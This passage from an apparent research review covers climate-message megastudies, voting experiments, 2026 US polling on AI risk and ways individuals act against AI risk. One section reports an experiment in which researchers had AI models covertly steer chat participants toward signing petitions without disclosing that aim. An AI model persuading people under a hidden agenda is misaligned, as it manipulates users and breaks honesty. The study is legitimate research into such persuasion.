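Among the 10,152 Democrats in the megastudy, 16 of the 17 messages raised public advocacy and eight raised political advocacy. The collective efficacy message raised both the most, by 9 and 4 points respectively. No message clearly raised either kind of advocacy among the 6,496 Republicans. The purity message had the clearest positive effect on Republicans, raising their financial advocacy by 7 points. This fits earlier research in which American conservatives put more weight than liberals on purity and sanctity.

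Goldwert and Vlasceanu's estimates imply that the collective efficacy message raised public advocacy by about 4 points and political advocacy by about 1 point among Republicans. The difference between the parties was not statistically significant for either score, and there were only about 360 Republicans per message, so these results do not show that Republicans ignore the message. The evidence for a party difference is better for some other messages. One, meant to reduce polarization, showed politicians from both parties celebrating an infrastructure law with climate provisions. It worked better on Democrats than on Republicans for both kinds of advocacy.

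Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, found that the effects of messages varied little by party. They mostly measured attitudes, so both results could be right. A message could make Republicans slightly more concerned about the climate without making them want to join a march.

### Whether a sense of efficacy explains the gains

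Goldwert and colleagues think the collective efficacy message worked mainly by convincing people that their actions can help, and that positive emotions added to the effect. This would fit the social identity model of collective action, in which belief in a group's ability to succeed is one of the main motives for joining in.

Part of their evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect on behavior passes through a change in beliefs. For public advocacy, belief in one's own ability to help accounted for about 54% of the effect. But participants rated their beliefs after they had been given the chance to act, and someone who has just promised to march may then say that marching works. In the smaller sample that this analysis used, estimates of the message's total effect on political advocacy ranged from −0.4 to +1.4 points, depending on the model, and none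 was distinguishable from zero, so there was little effect for beliefs to explain.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 1,986 new participants to the efficacy part of the message, the emotional part, both, or neither. Neither part alone clearly increased people's intention to attend a climate march, but the two together raised it by about 8 points. Efficacy alone did raise the intention to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels by 4 points, and the combination raised it by 8. The combination therefore seems to matter, but this experiment measured only intentions, so it cannot explain who writes letters or gives money.

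Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, give a reason to doubt that people's motivation to act depends mainly on how effective they think the action is. They tested 17 interventions on 7,624 US adults who accepted that humans are changing the climate. Thirteen raised people's estimates of how much good certain actions would do if many people took them, but only six made people intend to do more. Information about carbon footprints raised the estimates without affecting intentions. The exercise that raised intentions most asked people to imagine themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and it did not change the estimates.

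The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Sinclair and colleagues mostly told people how much carbon various actions save, while Goldwert and colleagues told them about a campaign that had won. Knowing how much carbon a vegetarian meal saves is quite different from believing that protesters can get a law passed. Sinclair's participants were also more liberal than the country as a whole, and that study measured only intentions.

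### Dropouts and the follow-up

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable at the start, but this can change if different kinds of people drop out from each. If a message about protests annoys skeptics so much that they close the browser, the people left in that group will look more active than the control group even if the message changed nobody's mind.

The number of people who dropped out differed slightly between groups in Goldwert's megastudy. The researchers used Lee bounds to check how much this could matter, recalculating each effect under the most and least favorable assumptions about who left. They say the leading messages held up, but the bounds Goldwert and Vlasceanu give for the collective efficacy message's effect on political advocacy run from −5 to +12 points. The worst case is unlikely, and a separate adjustment for dropouts left the results almost unchanged.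 Even so, the 6-point gain is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (4 to 8 points) suggests.

Two weeks later the researchers invited everyone back, and about a quarter (8,161 people) returned. The researchers found no differences between the control group and any other group, which they attribute to the small sample.

That explanation only partly works. The follow-up averaged about 450 people per group, enough to almost certainly detect an effect on public advocacy as large as the original one (0.30 standard deviations). It had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the original effect on political advocacy (0.16 standard deviations). So the gain in public advocacy probably did not last at full strength, although half of it could have persisted without being detected. The people who returned were also about nine years younger on average than the original sample, and they saw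 different petitions and newsletters.

*Preregistration* (2026) describes a more efficient design for a planned megastudy on trust in climate scientists. The researchers will recontact only the control group and the groups that saw the five most effective messages, about a week later. Concentrating on a few groups should make it easier to tell whether an effect has faded.

### What other megastudies found

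Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations.

In Goldwert's megastudy, by contrast, 13 of the 17 messages raised donations before any correction for multiple tests. Participants spent about five minutes on each message and often wrote about their own experiences, which may have involved them more than Voelkel's short messages did. But Voelkel's result deserves at least as much weight, because the journal accepted that study's plan in advance, whereas Goldwert and colleagues describe their separate analysis of donations as exploratory. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Jan Voelkel compares such messages to a session of physical therapy rather than surgery, because they don't fix the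 problem permanently.

No message in the 63-country megastudy increased work on the tree-planting task. Sinclair and colleagues note that one message, which made people feel bad about climate change, raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other message, but reduced work on the task. A campaign that judged messages by shares would therefore have chosen one that reduced this work.

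The same message may also work differently in different countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that telling people about the scientific consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The researchers built an online tool to help campaigners choose messages for particular audiences. Campaigners should use it cautiously, because the sample averages only about 80 people per message in each country. With nearly 700 combinations of message and country, some large gains and losses will appear by chance.

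It is hard to name a best message because the same message can do well on one outcome and badly on another. The letter to a child raised support for climate policy more than any other message across 63 countries, and it was among the best in Sinclair's study at raising intentions to act. In Goldwert's megastudy, it raised financial advocacy about as much as any other message but reduced the number of people who wrote to a representative.

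### Requests, canvassing and voting plans

The best evidence on political action that doesn't rely on surveys comes from experiments on voting. American election offices publish records of who voted, but not whom they voted for, so researchers can check whether people voted without asking them.

In 1998 Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to different kinds of nonpartisan encouragement to vote. In-person canvassing raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among the people it reached. Mail had a small effect and phone calls had none. Later canvassing experiments have mostly found smaller effects, but a personal visit remains one of the more reliable ways to get people to vote.

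Phone calls can increase turnout if they help people plan. *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports an experiment with 287,228 people before the 2008 Democratic presidential primary in Pennsylvania. One group got a standard call encouraging them to vote. Callers also asked a second group whether they intended to vote. They asked a third group that question and three more: what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Those three questions lead people to form an implementation intention.

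The planning call raised turnout by 4.1 points among the people it reached, while the other two calls had no clear effect. Nearly all the gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points. People who live with other voters may already make plans when they talk about election day, so the call gave them nothing new.

A request can also work by making people feel watched. In Michigan in 2006, Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed which of their neighbors had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after the next election. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got this letter and 29.7% among those who got nothing. The letter used a social norm and the threat of mild embarrassment, and made no argument about any issue or candidate. Many organizations would hesitate to put this kind of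 pressure on their own supporters.

The Environmental Voter Project, an American nonprofit, applies this kind of research to the climate. It uses data on individual voters to predict who cares most about the environment but seldom votes, then urges them to vote, usually without mentioning the environment. It assumes that they already have the right opinion and lack only the habit of voting. The organization counts how many of the people it contacts later become regular voters, but some of them would have started voting anyway. To measure how many votes it added, it would have to compare everyone it contacted with similar people it had randomly chosen not to contact.

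Voting is a favorable case for all these methods. Most adults already regard it as a duty, it happens on a fixed date, and people know roughly how to do it. Writing to a legislator has no deadline, and many people don't know where to send the letter. The results are therefore better evidence that requests and plans can work than of how much they would increase other political action.

Methods developed for face-to-face conversations may also work less well online. One of Goldwert's messages drew on a canvassing experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers had asked voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different. In the online version, participants watched a film about climate activists and were asked to write about their own experience of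 pollution or disaster. This message had no clear effect on political advocacy overall, and it was one of three that reduced letter writing. The subject and outcome also differed from those in the canvassing experiment, so this is not a fair test of the method.

### Persuading and mobilizing

Persuasion changes what people think, while mobilization gets them to act on what they already think. The Michigan letter mobilized people without persuading them of anything. The reverse is also common, as when a message makes people slightly more worried about the climate but does not get them to donate.

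Changing which candidate people choose can be much harder than getting them to vote. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections. Yet similar kinds of contact can raise turnout by several percentage points.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) measured persuasion and mobilization in the same experiments. The researchers had 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom each chat with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most participants, they instructed the model to get them to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions were about subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and banks that finance fossil fuels. The control group chatted with a model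 about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers then invited everyone to sign, and counted only people who went to a separate page and submitted their name and email address.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The control group was also invited to sign, so these figures measure the effect of the conversation beyond that of a direct request. They are far larger than most effects in the climate megastudies, though the petitions covered many subjects and signing one takes little effort. The effects on more demanding behavior were smaller. In the first study, people who had the conversations gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organization behind the petition. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a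 single petition about child poverty.

The second study compared eight ways of persuading people. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people form an if-then plan raised signing by 21.2 points, and a combination of all the methods raised it by 23.7. Across the eight methods, how much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (.85), but not with how many signed (−.16).

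Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 combinations of model and method in the first study and eight methods in the second, so they could have missed even a fairly strong correlation. All eight methods also had about the same effect on signing, which left little variation to correlate with the effects on opinions.

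The choice of method may explain only part of the improvement between the studies. Both studies used the same fact-based approach, but its effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16 points. Newer AI models or different petitions could explain that increase.

A better reason to separate persuasion from mobilization is that they affected different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. These earlier supporters resemble the willing but inactive people in the George Mason surveys, and a conversation of a few minutes was enough to get many of them to sign. If researchers had measured only opinions, they would have found little change in this group and might have concluded that talking to them was not worthwhile.

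Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns may struggle to reproduce these results, because the participants were paid to chat. Without payment, most people would probably ignore a chatbot that raised nuclear disarmament, and those who replied would tend to care about it already. The chatbot would then be a poor tool for changing minds, but this would matter less to a campaign that mainly wants its sympathizers to sign.

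## Surveys and message tests on AI risk

Most Americans say they want AI developed more slowly and under stricter rules, but few rank AI near the top of their concerns when they vote. The size of this gap varies widely between polls. Pollsters measure priority in different ways, and many questions about AI don't separate the fear of losing a job from the fear of human extinction.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

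In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too quickly". About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on these two priorities.

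Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults over almost the same days, September 24–27, according to EconoTimes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. "Guardrails" is vague and hard to oppose. The poll's question about independent safety standards is more informative because it includes a downside. Even if the standards slowed AI development, 86% would require companies to meet them and 9% would not. But slower development would mainly burden AI companies, so the answers don't show what respondents would give up themselves.

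Quinnipiac also offered four options for what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. The combined 77% is somewhat more than the 64% who told AP-NORC that development was too fast.

Every version of the question about being more careful with AI produces a clear majority for caution. If these opinions were shallow, they would vary more with the wording. The share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had also barely changed since Quinnipiac's March poll.

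Views on who should handle AI are much less settled. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters said Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% said Republicans would. Sixteen percent had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues in the poll. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The two polls covered different populations, but the wording probably explains more of the difference. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which pushes undecided people toward naming a party.

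### How the question changes the ranking

People can call any number of issues important if they rate them one at a time. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,917 registered voters from September 28 to October 4. Of these voters, 84% called the economy very important to their vote, 73% the future of democracy, 68% healthcare, 62% education, 59% immigration and 57% foreign policy. These figures add up to 403%, so the average voter called about four of the six issues very important.

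AP-NORC's October poll, the source of the 35% figure for AI, also didn't make people choose between issues. The percentages for the five issues that EconoTimes lists from it add up to 337%. AI does worse when people have to choose. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% picked AI when Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked people in September to pick priorities for the president and Congress. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. The pollsters sorted the answers into 17 named categories, none of which was AI, and put 2% under "other".

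| What respondents did | When | AI | Leading issue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named issues among the most important to their vote | October 8–12 | 35% | 85% (economy) | EconoTimes |
| Picked priorities for the president and Congress | September | 16% | 60% (cost of living) | Boudreau |
| Picked the two most important issues facing the country | July | 4% | 45% (cost of living) | Puck |
| Named the most important problem in their own words | October 10–12 | about 2% at most | 22% (inflation) | The Economist/YouGov |

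Every issue's share falls as the choice gets narrower, but AI's falls proportionally more. AI's 35% in the first row is about two-fifths of the economy's share, while its 4% in the third row is less than a tenth of the share for the cost of living. Many people consider AI an important issue, but very few rank it first. These ratios are rough because the polls differ in date and population as well as format. The last row may also leave out a few people who are concerned about AI, since a coder could file "AI is taking our jobs" under the economy.

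Questions about AI can draw higher importance ratings when they are narrower, and voters seem to rank the construction of data centers above AI itself. In Gallup's poll of registered voters on October 1–19, 30% rated data center construction extremely important to their vote, according to EconoTimes. "Extremely important" is a demanding standard, since only 47% gave that rating to the situation in Iran, which Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, lists among the three leading issues.

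AI ranked very low among voters' issues in surveys after the November 3 election. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal conducted one of them, said in a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the far larger AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues together.

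But Cygnal's respondents did show some concern about AI. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI.

These results are compatible with the 1%. A voter can prefer one candidate's tougher position on AI and still vote for the other because of gas prices. AI can decide a vote only if the candidates differ on it, the voter knows that they do, and the difference outweighs the voter's other concerns. Majorities of both parties' supporters think AI is developing too fast, and many people trust neither party to deal with it, so probably few races in 2026 met all three conditions. The 1% therefore reflects the choice of candidates as much as how much voters care about AI.

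Congressional staff seem to have judged correctly how voters rank AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in the spring, 6% of senior staff on Capitol Hill expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in November. AI is outside the top three in every poll in the table. However, such rankings don't show that 86% of the public supports safety standards.

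### Whether the concern is still dormant

AI ranked low in other countries too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

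The share of Americans naming AI as a priority in Navigator's polls was 7% in December 2025 and more than doubled in the next nine months. Over the same period, favorable opinion of AI fell from 49% to 42%, and unfavorable opinion rose from 41% to 51%. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. YouGov titled its report on a September 18–21 poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

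Some of the increase may be temporary. Both September polls followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, and people tend to rate an issue as more important while it is in the news. Even after its share doubled, AI was a priority for fewer than one in five people in Navigator's poll, compared with 44% for jobs and 38% for healthcare.

Concern about AI was still "dormant" in votes for Congress in November 2026, but not in local votes on data centers, where the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 ballot contests that Mills mentions. Those votes may not have been about AI risk. In Navigator's poll, people's main worries about data centers were energy use and utility bills (44%) and water (38%), which could also be reasons to oppose other industrial sites, such as an aluminum smelter.

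### Which dangers people have in mind

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026) asked 2,545 adults online on October 9–13 to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, so its results can separate different worries about AI (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

| Possible consequence of AI | Adults who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
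| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

By this measure, half as many people worry about extinction as about jobs. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks earlier, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. Most of that difference comes from the questions. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% has good reason to be concerned but would be right not to call the risk high. Quinnipiac's 73% also includes the 35% who were only somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are close to the 33% in the table.

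The third of adults who see a high risk of human extinction are still a large group, which is hard to reconcile with only 4% choosing AI as one of the country's two most important issues. If they meant their answer literally, AI ought to matter more to them than grocery prices. Some may expect the danger to come much later, or doubt that a member of Congress could reduce it. Others may have chosen "high risk" to express a general dislike of AI. In the Campbell paradigm, answering a survey is an easy behavior, so it is not odd for a respondent to select "high risk" and then vote on another issue.

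Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the worst outcomes. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious.

People also seem to fear human misuse more than AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This makes it harder to interpret AP-NORC's finding that eight in ten want AI kept "under human control". The phrase could mean preventing a machine takeover, but it could equally mean having a doctor check a diagnosis or a manager read a job application, so those respondents can't all be counted as worried about catastrophe.

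Many people who think AI is bad for society don't think it is bad for them. In the ABC poll, 57% said it was bad for society, but people split evenly on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Adults under 30 were the most likely to say it was bad for society, at 65%. Their criticism evidently doesn't come from unfamiliarity, because young adults are also among the heaviest users. In Navigator's poll, 75% of those aged 18 to 34 used AI at least once a week.

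Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told the Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one particular thing AI had done. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argued that the public sees AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable. In the Seismic survey, women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI than average.

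If this is right, polls that list AI as a separate issue underestimate concern about it. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace her will probably choose "jobs" from the list. But the same could be said of almost any issue that overlaps with the economy, including climate change.

### A test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which of these worries would get people to act. Two of the four authors work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four have a professional interest in mobilizing the public, which gives them a reason to conclude that good messages can build a movement, but no obvious reason to favor one theme over another.

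They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the best and the worst. Researchers call this "maximum difference scaling", or MaxDiff. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

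Each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose one as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be 0.17. This method improves on a rating scale because respondents can't call every message excellent.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also scored most consistently, with little difference between the best and worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. In the fuller results, existential risk was the worst or second worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it was the weakest "across all demographics".

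MaxDiff scores only compare messages with one another. Respondents pick one "best" and one "worst" message in each question, so the scores average about zero whether all 18 messages are excellent or all are useless. The test therefore shows that people found messages about extinction less compelling than messages about jobs, but without a control group who saw no message, it can't support the paper's conclusion that messages about extinction fail to move people.

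When people in the Seismic survey rated their concerns separately, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at about 60% too, in that survey and others, which makes it about as common as concern about jobs. Extinction came last only when people had to choose among concerns, much as AI itself does in polls about voting.

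Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages was a story about a good AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality. It did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A different set of messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

Respondents in the study judged messages but had no chance to act on them. The paper says the aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but it also says respondents picked the most "compelling" message. The experiments on political action give reasons to distrust both kinds of judgment. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, how much a method changed people's opinions did not predict how many signed a petition.

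The same researchers' focus groups raise doubts about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain rather than get involved in politics.

### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction are weak, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

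The first explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, these make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs, so they would notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it. The theory is disputed, and *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022), a multi-laboratory replication project, failed to reproduce one of its basic effects. The explanation also fits the message test poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are just as much a reminder of death, yet they scored higher. Children was one of the two strongest themes, and focus group participants talking about children kept returning to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots.

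The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement seems unrealistic to them. Psychologists have demonstrated this bias since the 1970s, even in highly educated people. But the bias concerns how people extrapolate a series of numbers, which nobody needs to do to react to a one-sentence message. It should also make people dismiss warnings about mass unemployment, which depend on fast progress as well, yet jobs was the strongest theme.

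The third explanation is that extinction has nothing to do with anyone's personal experience. Psychologists have good evidence for a "self-reference effect", in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Remembering is not the same as acting, but this explanation fits the results best, since most people have had a job or know a child. The fit is still loose. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them have retired. People without children ranked messages about children second. Both groups may have been thinking more about people they love, or about what is fair, than about themselves.

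The paper discusses an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States and which the paper credits with influencing the public. It argues that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through bombing in the Second World War. That is a reasonable defense of the third explanation, but the film's influence weakens the first, because a vivid film about mass death could not engage the public if fear of death stopped people from listening.

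Vividness alone might explain most of the pattern. If so, warnings about AI catastrophe would become more persuasive after a serious accident, or even a widely reported near miss. The paper also cites Google search volume, which was very low for "AI extinction" throughout and near zero for "AI regulation" until news of AI-related suicides in August 2025. Searches follow the news closely, and the authors accept that search volume is a limited measure of lasting interest.

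### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, and others described its immediate harms or its benefits.

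Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which was much higher in every condition. This agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues on what worries people most, but it is evidence against their claim that people defensively reject warnings about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design is stronger on this question because random assignment lets them measure the headlines' effect.

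Their experiments tested only the effect of reading a few headlines once, and years of news coverage could still displace other subjects. Like the message test, the experiments measured what people said and not what they did.

A campaign could still have good reason to avoid the subject of extinction. An advertisement has room for one subject, so if messages about jobs move more people, every advertisement about extinction wastes some of the budget. This is true even if warnings about extinction do no harm.

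Trippenbach and colleagues hope that mobilizing people around everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws requiring independent audits or safety testing before release, and regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. The authors compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single cause called "the environment". They call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and warn that the pressure could lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. Parents who wanted their children protected might then reasonably be satisfied.

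## What individuals can do about AI risk and what they have done

AI has no obvious equivalent to the carbon footprint, which everyone can shrink. For people who pay for a chatbot, the subscription comes closest. One subscription is a larger share of all chatbot subscriptions than one person's footprint is of global emissions, so subscribers may be able to do as much about AI as about climate change.

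### A subscription and a carbon footprint

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

share of revenue = $240 / $68 billion ≈ 3.5 billionths

An average American causes roughly 14 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and the world emits about 38 billion tons from fossil fuels.

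share of emissions = 14 tons / 38 billion tons ≈ 0.4 billionths

The comparison favors the subscription because it uses one company's revenue but the whole world's emissions. But the whole AI industry would need about $600 billion in annual revenue for $240 to be as small a share of it as one American's footprint is of world emissions. Canceling a subscription also takes only a few minutes, while nobody can cut their footprint to zero.

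Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted, so each ton avoided does a tiny but predictable amount of good. Some of that good can be lost, because people who drive less make fuel slightly cheaper for everyone else. Even so, the link between emissions and warming is far closer than any link between an AI developer's revenue and the danger from its products.

For one thing, the money may go to another developer. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments by 174 million US consumers, which found that people increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes. Someone who switches between them only changes which company gets the $240. If the new company is less careful, the switch could increase the risk.

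Developers can also manage without much of this money. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 about Anthropic's stock market filing, subscriptions, including those sold to businesses, brought in about 20% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. If every subscriber left, Anthropic would lose about $13.6 billion a year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover that loss for more than ten years. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Ten million people would have to cancel $20 monthly subscriptions to reduce revenue by that much in one quarter.

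This calculation may understate Anthropic's vulnerability to a boycott. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so it needs to keep growing, and a mass boycott might frighten investors more than the lost sales alone would. But that pressure would not necessarily make Anthropic safer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company that expects to lose to its rivals could respond to falling revenue by spending less on safety.

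Most people have no AI subscription to cancel. Lisa reports that only 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026. A free user who quits saves the company money at first. Anthropic counts the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing cost. It accepts this cost partly because people who get used to Claude on their own may bring it to work.

Users who quit also give up a useful tool. Some household climate actions, such as turning down the heating, save money, but quitting a free chatbot does not, and a person who uses one for work may lose hours every week.

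### Other ways to act

| Action | Cost to the person | How it could reduce risk | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using or not paying for AI | Loss of a useful tool | Developers earn less | Probably close to none for one person |
| Joining a boycott | Low if a rival product will do | Lost sales and bad publicity put pressure on a company | A brief drop in use, with no demonstrated effect on safety |
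| Taking or refusing a job | Possibly a large salary | Developers lose skilled staff or gain cautious staff | Unmeasured |
| Donating | Any amount | Researchers and campaigners can do more | Unmeasured for small donors |
| Writing to legislators or agencies | Minutes to hours | Officials learn what people want | Little visible response to comments on AI |
| Objecting to a data center | Evenings at public meetings | Developers get less computing power, or get it later | Many projects stopped or delayed |
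| Protesting | Hours, and sometimes the risk of arrest | Press coverage and pressure on companies | Unclear |
| Voting | Usually an hour or less | Elects people who would regulate AI | Depends on whether candidates differ on AI |

Most of these actions are political, and in several of them one person makes up a much larger share of the total than one subscriber does of a company's revenue. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so each one's share of its workforce is more than 50,000 times as large as a subscriber's share of its revenue. But if someone refuses a job there, the company can usually hire someone else, so it loses only the difference between the person who refused and the person who accepted. People who fear AI also disagree about whether to avoid such jobs or take them and push for caution from inside. Few people are offered these jobs, and nobody counts those who turn them down.

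A $240 donation would fund about 1/4,000 of the work of a campaign group with a $1 million budget. If such groups have any effect on policy, donating the price of a subscription probably does more than canceling one. The opposition has more money, though. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports AI-friendly policies, has raised more than $125 million. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million of it, which equals $240 donations from about 104,000 people.

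A single vote seldom decides an election, and few congressional races in 2026 gave voters a clear choice on AI. Votes in a legislature can be much closer. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban new data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). A few letters to the right representative there might have mattered more than thousands sent to Congress.

### Opposition to data centers

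The clearest case of people acting against AI is local opposition to data centers. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one, EconoTimes reports. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Groups opposing data centers |
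|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | at least 142, in 24 states |
| January to March 2026 | about $130 billion | 833, in 49 states |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 843, in 49 states |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. There were at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 in the second. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) adds that those 45 were more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Fortune (2026) reported 396 groups at the end of 2025, so the number doubled in three months and then almost stopped growing.

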